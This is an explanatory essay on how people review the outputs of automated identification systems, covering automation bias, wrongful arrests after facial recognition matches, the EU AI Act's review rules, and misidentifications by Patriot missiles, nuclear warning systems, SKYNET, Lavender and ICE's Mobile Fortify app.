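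These experiments mostly used made-up labels, which were wrong far more often than good software is. In 2022, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock based theirs on a real algorithm, adding a few errors. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reanalysed results from 101 of the participants, who averaged 75.8% alone and 85.0% with the software's help. The software alone scored 97.6%. People missed some of its errors and also overruled many of its correct answers. Automation bias therefore explains only some of their mistakes, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical could lead them to overrule even more correct answers.

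In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) told 94 people different things about how accurate the same software was. Its real accuracy was about 93%. People who believed it was 70% accurate rejected more of its wrong answers than people who believed it was 95% accurate, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

Other information about a candidate can mislead reviewers more than the similarity score does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to pick him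 as the culprit than the others.

In a second task, one candidate had a randomly assigned note saying that he had committed similar crimes. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% picked him, compared with 33% expected by chance. This task used black men's faces and the first used white men's, so the type of information may not be the only reason the results differed. But police galleries often consist of people with records, and an officer who reads the record before comparing the faces may see a resemblance that isn't there.

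### Reviewers who rarely see a mistake

Airport staff who search bags for weapons are more likely to miss one if they rarely see one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Megan Papesh, who studied it in identity checks with Stephen Goldinger, writes in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* that the effect is far stronger when people match unfamiliar faces.

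In one study, volunteers each judged more than 200 pairs of photographs, comparing recent photographs with student ID photographs up to seven years older (Medical Xpress, 2014). When half of the pairs showed different people, volunteers missed about a quarter of the mismatches according to Mueller and colleagues, or about a fifth according to Medical Xpress. When only 10% of the pairs showed different people, they missed nearly half of the mismatches.

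This effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In one series, people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. But professional experience doesn't seem to protect against it. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to IDs, and attributes their errors partly to limited awareness of how often they are wrong.

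If the effect occurs in police work, a reviewer catches a smaller share of the software's mistakes as the software improves. In London in 2026, only about one live alert in 170 was false. An officer might work for months without seeing a false alert, and would reasonably expect the next alert to be right. Better software is still worth having. If an upgrade cuts false alerts by 90% and reviewers then miss twice as large a share of them, the number that get through falls by 80%.

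In a retrospective search, low prevalence may instead make reviewers more likely to overlook the right person than to accept the wrong one. Police Scotland's searches produced a match or lead only 1.5% of the time, so its reviewers must be used to rejecting every candidate.

### When the reviewer is a witness

Police sometimes put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and ask a witness whether the culprit is there. The witness is comparing faces, as the software did, so their choice is not independent confirmation. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* lists nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from such a line-up. They include Porcha Woodruff, Christopher Gatlin and Robert Dillon.

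The study, from July 2026, tested whether gallery size affects these mistakes. The researchers searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots of black men for a "culprit" who was not enrolled, and took the top-ranked stranger from each. They put each of these lookalikes in a line-up with the same five other strangers.

The witnesses were 104 students. Each studied a photograph of a culprit, then sorted eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a one-minute break, they saw the line-up one face at a time. Each student did this for six culprits.

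| Gallery searched | Chose the lookalike | Chose another stranger | Chose nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| about 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Witnesses chose the lookalike only slightly more often than the average stranger in the line-up when the software had searched either of the two smaller galleries, but more than twice as often when it had searched the largest. When the line-up included the real culprit, they picked him 54.9% of the time. After a search of 500 photographs, witnesses are therefore about 6.7 times as likely to choose the software's candidate if he is the culprit as if he is a lookalike, but only 2.7 times as likely after a search of 24,000.

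The researchers also report that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant.

The study used eight culprits from one demographic group, and the researchers had to replace two of the six first-round culprits before testing the largest gallery. The error rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 photographs, so nobody can use these results to calculate the rate for a gallery of millions. The trend is still worrying, because the search for Robert Williams covered about 49 million photographs. A real witness may also have seen the culprit only briefly, while these students had studied several clear photographs minutes earlier.

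### Making the check more independent

The simplest remedy is to keep the software's answer from the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing criminal records from the screen, hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. The order matters because fingerprint examiners in an earlier experiment more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of the list, even though the order was random. A less strict version lets the reviewer see the score only after recording a decision, and logs any change. The FBI adopted a similar sequence for fingerprints after the Mayfield case.

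Mueller and colleagues compared people who saw the software's score with people who saw only its verdict, using a test in which 10% of pairs were mismatches. Both groups' accuracy improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". They were also overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the software. This is a reason to prefer a score to a bare verdict, but it doesn't show that reviewers should see either one before they decide. In live face recognition, hiding the verdict is hardly possible, because an officer who receives an alert already knows that the software has found a match.

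An agency could plant known mismatches among the real matches, so that reviewers could no longer assume an alert meant the software had found someone. This would also measure the reviewers' error rate, and it could be done during on-screen review, before any officer approaches anyone.

Planting enough mismatches to overcome the low-prevalence effect would add a lot of work for reviewers. For the Metropolitan Police's roughly 2,880 alerts in 2026, about 300 planted mismatches would have raised the share of false alerts to 10%, the level at which Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers missed nearly half of the mismatches. Raising it to 50% would have taken about 2,850, doubling the reviewers' work.

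Choosing better reviewers looks like a relatively cheap way to improve review. Passport staff in White and colleagues' test scored from 20% to 85%, and their scores were unrelated to their time in the job. An agency could test applicants on lists of possible matches from its own software and turn away the weakest. Job titles are a poor substitute for such a test. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, at least one forensic examiner scored below the median student.

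Reviewers also need the option of saying they can't tell. Forensic examiners gave the highest rating, +3, to only 0.9% of pairs of different people, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. A police force could require a +3 before considering an arrest and treat anything lower as a reason for further inquiries. This would miss more true matches, and the low error rate might not hold for lookalikes that modern software finds among millions of faces.

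### Two reviewers and the EU's rule

A second reviewer helps most when neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately. Combining two super-recognisers raised their median accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.98, and four forensic examiners combined reached a median of 1, a perfect score. One examiner combined with the best 2017 algorithm did better than two examiners combined, probably because people and software make different mistakes. That gain also depends on the examiner judging the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer.

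Two reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake. Suppose each accepts 40% of lookalikes on average. If their errors were independent, 16% of lookalikes would get past both. But if half of the lookalikes are so close that each reviewer has a 70% chance of accepting them, and the other half have only a 10% chance, the average is still 40% but 25% get past both. Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses some true matches.

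The EU's AI Act requires human review of remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective face recognition. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

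The best part of the rule is its requirement that reviewers confirm a match separately. Howard and colleagues found that another person's answer sways people as much as a computer's, so a second reviewer who knows that the first has confirmed a match is a weaker safeguard. Four experts wrongly agreed that the Madrid fingerprint was Brandon Mayfield's. In British retrospective searches, the investigating officer who checks a match presumably knows that a trained user has already accepted it.

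The paragraph doesn't define competence. The passport officers who judged fewer than half of the lists correctly were trained and did the work every day, but two such reviewers would give much less protection than two skilled examiners. The paragraph also doesn't require agencies to hide the software's score from reviewers or to measure reviewers' errors. Another part of Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much if people follow labels even when told to ignore them.

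The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to jail or deportation. An exception might be reasonable for a live alert that leads only to a short conversation, since the person could be gone before a second reviewer had looked. It is much harder to justify before an arrest based on a retrospective search, when a second comparison would take minutes or hours and a mistake could put someone in jail for months.

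Two skilled reviewers who follow the rule perfectly are still comparing the same two photographs. If the software has found a stranger who looks almost exactly like the culprit, adding a third or fourth reviewer will do less to expose the mistake than one piece of evidence unrelated to the face.

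## Independent evidence before an arrest

Evidence is independent of a face match if the software's choice of a person doesn't make that evidence any more likely to point to them. For an innocent suspect, this means:

P(evidence | innocent and matched) = P(evidence | innocent)

The evidence has to be independent of the match if the suspect is innocent, and also if the suspect is guilty. If both conditions are met, a detective can multiply the likelihood ratio of the evidence by that of the match.

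A witness who picks the matched photograph from a line-up does not provide independent evidence, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the culprit. For the same reason, a detective's second look at the two pictures is not independent, and a description such as "thin, with a beard" adds little. Phone location, bank records and number-plate cameras usually provide independent evidence, because they show where someone was rather than what they look like. An alibi usually does too, though a recorded work meeting is much stronger than a spouse's word.

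### From a match to an arrest

Suppose any of 100 million adults could have committed a robbery, 10 million of them are in the gallery, and a search returns one man. The algorithm finds an enrolled person 90% of the time and has a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 9 million.

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause, the American standard for an arrest, can't be reduced to a percentage. The example therefore uses its own threshold for guilt, odds of 10 to 1 (about 91%), which is the right one if a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a missed one.

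| Evidence, in the order police receive it | Likelihood ratio | Odds that he is the robber | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 100 million | almost zero |
| Face match | 9 million | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| The victim picks him from a line-up | 2 | 1 to 6 | 15% |
| A camera recorded his car near the scene | 200 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| His employer's records place him at a meeting 100 miles away | 1/500 | 1 to 14 | 7% |

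The line-up has a low ratio because witnesses often choose a lookalike whom software has found in a large gallery. The car has a ratio of 200 if cameras near the scene would record the cars of 60% of guilty suspects and 0.3% of innocent ones. The alibi's ratio is correct if half of innocent suspects could produce such records but only one in 1,000 guilty suspects could.

The car evidence raises the probability above the threshold, but the alibi lowers it below what the face match alone gave. A brother who borrowed the car could explain the face match, the victim's choice and the camera record, so even the car evidence may not be fully independent of the face match.

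Where a suspect lives can matter as much as the car. If half of all robbers live in the town where they commit the robbery, and one adult in 1,000 lives there, a local address has a likelihood ratio of 500. It would raise the odds from 1 to 11 after the match to 45 to 1. An address hundreds of miles away would roughly halve them. (In a gallery of local people, a local address would add almost nothing, because nearly everyone enrolled has one.)

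### Four wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police report of the software's match to him was marked in capital letters as only a lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Before the arrest, detectives showed a line-up to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video. She was comparing the same faces as the software, so her choice added almost no independent evidence. Nobody asked Williams for an alibi before arresting him. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2020 that he had posted a video on Instagram while driving home from work at about the time of the theft.

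Police had evidence suggesting that Robert Dillon was the wrong man. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), software flagged Dillon, from Fort Myers, as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Witnesses then picked him from a line-up. The ACLU of Florida says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon had told police he had never been to the town, and that number-plate cameras had no record of his car near the restaurant.

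*A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports a further allegation, made in a proposed new complaint, that police kept contradictory face searches from the judge. If these allegations are true, the investigation failed when police applied for the warrant. The lack of plate records was modest evidence by itself. If cameras would have caught a guilty driver 70% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. But the judge needed to know about it, because the face match and the line-up were two comparisons of the same face.

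Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A detective had compared the suspect's image with her driving licence and social media photographs and decided that they showed the same woman. Her lawyer later obtained bank records showing her making everyday purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case within a week of police seeing them. The police could have asked for those records before the arrest, but nobody used them until she had been in jail for months.

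Police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes and held him for nearly ten hours despite his alibi. Facial recognition software had matched his photograph, which police had kept after an earlier arrest that didn't lead to a charge. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, said that the arrest was based on its officers' own visual comparison after the match. The officers treated their comparison as a separate reason to arrest him, although it relied on the same resemblance as the software's match.

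### Why nobody knows the number or the rate

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, online by April 2026, lists at least 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. This is a minimum, since the count includes only people who found out police had used the software and whose cases became public.

Some people arrested after a face recognition match never find out that police used the software. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes the case of Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a warrant from Louisiana. The Louisiana sheriff's office had also obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, and later withdrew all of them. None of the sworn statements behind the warrants mentioned face recognition, and the judge had signed the warrants on the word of "a credible source".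 Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that once police have a suspect and physical evidence, the official account can leave out the software's role. A defendant who pleads guilty may never learn of it.

A rate per search would also require the number of searches, and the US has no national count. New York police alone ran about 26,000, with gaps in oversight, according to *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Even a reliable rate per search would understate the danger to someone under arrest, because most searches don't lead to an arrest. If police made 1,000 arrests from 100,000 searches and ten were wrong, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 searches but 1 in 100 arrests. Nobody has published these figures for the US, so the 14 known cases can't show whether such mistakes are very rare or common.

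### What inspectors found in British searches

Britain at least counts its searches, and recorded 291,341 in the year to March 2026, about 15% more than the 252,798 that POST gives for 2024. The newer figure is from CaraComp's *291,341 UK police searches* (2026), which summarises the November 2026 review by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The Home Office had asked for the inspection after tests showed that the algorithm in the Police National Database was biased.

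About 74% of the searches, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that some officers treated a match as evidence or made too few checks, and that some forces searched with unsuitable images. Police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without anyone being able to find out why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes more people to a false match.

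The 74% figure doesn't show how often the software found the right person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that only 1.5% of Police Scotland's searches of the same database produced a match or lead. If that rate applied here, about one in every 49 searches with a possible match would have produced a match or lead.

HMICFRS doesn't oppose the technology. In 2025 it encouraged forces to make fuller use of these searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. The data protection regulator found similar weaknesses in August 2026 and called for better training, clearer records and more care over where the images come from, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

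The police have good reasons for wanting facial recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect typically took minutes with a face search and about 14 days without one. South Wales officers ran a search using security camera images and arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. A court jailed him for life. A later version of the factsheet includes the case of a man who admitted 79 burglaries. After riots in the summer of 2024, retrospective searches led to 127 arrests, according to UK Parliament's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that its use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest.

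Arrest figures do not show how many suspects were convicted, and a force can only count the wrongful arrests it has recognised. Still, identifying a violent attacker two weeks sooner could prevent another attack. That benefit comes mostly from getting a name quickly, so if a search saves 13 days, an officer can spend one of them checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime and still save 12.

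### Rules against relying on a match alone

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented it. On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit over the arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith said the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law.

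According to the Uniting Now newsletter *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026), the search had matched the suspect to two men. One was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the other had a Facebook profile. They couldn't both be the suspect, so without other evidence favouring one of them, each was at most 50% likely to be him. Meredith found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

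The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the detective, who denies wrongdoing, may still win. It also doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. In August 2025 another federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, and the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. Adding a line-up to a match may therefore protect police from liability they might face with a match alone, even though it may hardly change the odds that the suspect is guilty.

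Detroit has since closed this gap in its own rules. Its 2019 policy treated matches as leads but did not prevent Woodruff's arrest in 2023. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. Newswav's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that officers may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match, or based on a line-up that came from a face search. The settlement also required the force to review earlier cases in which it used face recognition to get a warrant, which could identify people who never knew why police suspected them.

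Florence, the Kentucky town where police arrested Osorio, also had a leads-only policy, according to the complaint in that case. Police can easily evade such a rule if judges don't learn what the search returned. Mary Fan, a law professor, argues that commentators have focused on whether such searches are constitutional and neglected the rules of evidence. Her *Suspecting with Data* (2025) proposes evidentiary safeguards to reduce mistaken arrests, secrecy and the impression that machines are infallible. One useful safeguard would be to make police disclose every candidate they considered and every check that found nothing. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

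Article 26(10) of the EU's AI Act forbids police to rely solely on a retrospective face search for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. It also requires a court or another independent authority to approve the search, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless police are using it to make a first identification of a suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence. EU lawmakers have postponed this rule, too, to December 2027. The word "solely" is a weakness, because if a line-up or an officer's second look counts as further evidence, the rule would have permitted the arrests of Williams and Choudhury.

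On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced plans to regulate police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, independent tests of police software for bias, and a statutory code of practice that police would have to follow. It doesn't mention a requirement for independent evidence before an arrest, although the code could include one. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what would go into the law and what into the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

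### Could a high probability ever be enough?

These rules rest on the assumption that a match alone should never be enough for an arrest, however accurate the software becomes. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since L. Jonathan Cohen described the gatecrasher puzzle in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator chosen at random. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet making him pay seems unjust, and it would still seem so if 95% of the spectators hadn't paid.

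In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence should be causally connected to what the defendant did. A witness who saw the defendant climb the fence provides such evidence, because his climbing caused the witness's report. The number of gatecrashers would be almost the same whether or not he had paid. By this standard, a face match is better evidence than the rodeo figures, because if the suspect is the robber, his own face produced the image that the software matched.

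In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used a different test, asking whether a court would still have blamed the defendant if he had been innocent. A court relying on the rodeo figures would have, because the evidence would have been the same, but a court relying on a good witness probably would not have.

A face search gives a less clear answer. If the robber had been someone outside the gallery, the search in the earlier example would still have had a 63% chance of returning at least one innocent person. That person probably wouldn't have been this man, but would have looked like the robber, and police would have had the same reason to make an arrest.

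The same three philosophers doubt that courts should care about this test for its own sake, and offer a reason based on incentives. If a court will make someone pay merely for being at the rodeo, buying a ticket doesn't protect them. Similarly, obeying the law doesn't protect people from arrests based on resemblance, because they can't avoid looking like a criminal in another state.

Others reply that all evidence is statistical. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence which seems to be about an individual also depends on generalisations. People trust a witness who had a clear view because such witnesses are usually right. If witnesses of a certain kind are right 80% of the time and a test is right 99% of the time, a system that acts on the witnesses and rejects the test will harm more innocent people. This reply is hard to answer, and courts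 already accept part of it. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the English Court of Appeal held that a jury could consider a case that depended entirely on DNA left at the scene, where the chance of a coincidental match was one in a billion.

The better objection to relying on a face match alone is that the match is rarely likely enough to be correct, and nobody can easily show when it is. If the odds that a person is the target start at 1 to 100 million, raising them to 10 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of a billion. An algorithm with a hit rate of 90% would need a false match rate of about 1 in 1.1 billion, and showing that its rate is that low would take about 3.3 billion independent comparisons without a false match.

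Even then, identical twins would keep a match from being certain. One person in 150 has an identical twin, so unless police know whether the suspect does, a match can be at most about 99.3% likely to be right on average. That is enough for the arrest threshold in the example, but not for an action that requires 99.9%. If the suspect does have a twin, the probability can't exceed 50% without other evidence. A record of where each twin was at the time could settle the question.

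## Lethal force, missile warning and deportation

Brandon Mayfield and Angela Lipps were both still alive and in the country when the evidence that cleared them turned up. If the wrong person is killed or deported, such evidence may come too late, so nearly all the safeguards have to apply beforehand.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The US Patriot system tracks airborne objects by radar, classifies them with software and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

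The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The software had classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. Eleven days later, on 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

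The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each hostile missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, but they made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The other nine engagements were against hostile missiles. With so few hostile missiles, the system could have fired on only about one friendly flight in 4.6 million for 99.9% of its engagements to be correct.

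Two checks came between the software's classification and a launch. One was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The Board found that IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Even with a better system, getting no reply would be weak evidence that a target is hostile. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, no reply has a likelihood ratio of at most ten, which raises starting odds of 1 to 4,500 to no more than 1 to 450.

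The other check was the crew. The Board found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their other tracking skills had atrophied. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence minister blamed the loss of the Tornado partly on a failure of its IFF and partly on inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

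The battery may have shot down the F/A-18 without anyone deciding to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire, and that the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. He was right that hostile aircraft were rare, but the crews thought they were facing missiles, and a rule against shooting at aircraft doesn't help when the software has misidentified one.

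The design was automatic for good reason. A ballistic missile arrives within minutes, and the coalition feared chemical warheads, so failing to fire could also have killed people. The Board accepted that crews would need this design in a heavy missile attack, but nine missiles in 30 days did not amount to one. The Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

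### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning centres look for something rarer still. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every alarm of one has been false. Three episodes are the best known:

| Date | What the system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the US | Data from a training scenario got into the live warning computers |
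| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip put the digit 2 where there should have been zeros |
| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust |

False missile alarms led American fighters to take off in 1979 and bomber crews to start their engines in 1980. Warning staff often had to assess possible threats. In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that staff had held about 150 conferences in 18 months to do so.

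The main technical safeguard is to require two kinds of sensor to agree, which the US military calls dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile several minutes later. Sunlight can fool an infrared sensor, and a flock of birds or the rising moon can fool a radar, but none of these fools both. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. A shared fault that caused false alarms in both on one day in 10,000 would make same-day false alarms about 100 times as frequent.

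The American alarms came from this kind of shared fault. The sensors were working, but the computers that processed or relayed their data introduced errors. Two sensors that appear to agree on a screen are no protection if the same computer generated both readings in error. Officers recognised the alarms as false by checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no sign of an attack.

The five launches reported in 1983 were not five pieces of evidence either, because one satellite system had produced them all under the same lighting conditions. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that the radars had seen nothing. (This account rests largely on what he and a retired Soviet commander said in the 1990s.)

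I think Petrov's decision is weaker evidence than it looks that a human makes a good last check, though it is often used to show this. No attack has ever come, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have an equally perfect record. We can't tell from the record how often officers would recognise a real attack.

Waiting for a second sensor takes up several minutes of a missile's flight of about half an hour, and an enemy might blind the radars first. But a government can't recall missiles it launches on a false alarm, and if it waits and is attacked, it could still retaliate from submarines at sea.

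### SKYNET's error rates

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about SKYNET, a program that searched phone records in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The software analysed whom people called, when, and where they travelled, using data from about 55 million phones. According to the slides, when the threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%, or 0.008% for an improved version.

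Suppose each phone belonged to one person and 550 of the 55 million people were couriers, or one in 100,000. The software would find 275 of them.

| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 6% |

Even these rates are uncertain. Christian Grothoff and Jens Porup wrote in Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA had only seven known couriers and compared them with 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. In a sample of that size, a rate of 0.008% means about eight false positives.

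Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores, and the slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A journalist who interviews al-Qaeda's leaders makes some of the same journeys and calls as a courier, and the software could not use phone records to distinguish the two.

The slides don't show what anyone did with the results. Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes, but the published documents don't link a score to a strike or describe the checks in between. A list with a precision of 6% could be a sensible starting point for analysts who then gather other evidence, but using it as a list of people to kill would be indefensible.

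### Lavender and the Israeli denial

What the public knows about Lavender comes mostly from anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described Lavender as an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to them:

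- it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war
- a manual check of several hundred results found it right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved its wide use
- officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own directives. Both accounts include a computer system that brings together intelligence on individuals, but they differ on whether it picked the targets and how much checking followed.

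If the officers' figures are right and the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the false positive rate would have been about 0.16%, almost the same as SKYNET's first figure. Lavender's precision would still have been far higher than SKYNET's, but only because militants made up a much larger share of the population.

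Under the cost rule, killing someone on a 90% probability that he is a militant is justified only if a wrongful killing is at most nine times as bad as missing a militant, before counting any bystanders. The check the officers described, confirming that the target was male, would hardly have raised that probability. If nearly everyone on the list was a man, the check has a likelihood ratio close to one. Even a careful comparison would be hard in 20 seconds. Australian passport officers judged fewer than half of their candidate lists correctly in roughly that time.

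### Mobile Fortify and deportation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adopted a phone app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government records for a match. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the result can include the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images.

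In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat a match from their face-recognition app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app shows that the person is not a citizen. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union contrasts this with the widespread caution about face matches among American police. Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), a summary on a campaign site, describes the app's matches as leads, not positive identifications.

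In October 2025, officers in Oregon scanned a detained woman twice with a facial recognition app. It returned two different names, both wrong, according to an official's testimony obtained for 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The mismatch alone showed that at least one result was false. An online encyclopedia entry, *Mobile Fortify*, describes a citizen held by officers who believed he was in the country illegally. They said he "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity" before they released him. None of these reports describes a deportation caused by a false match.

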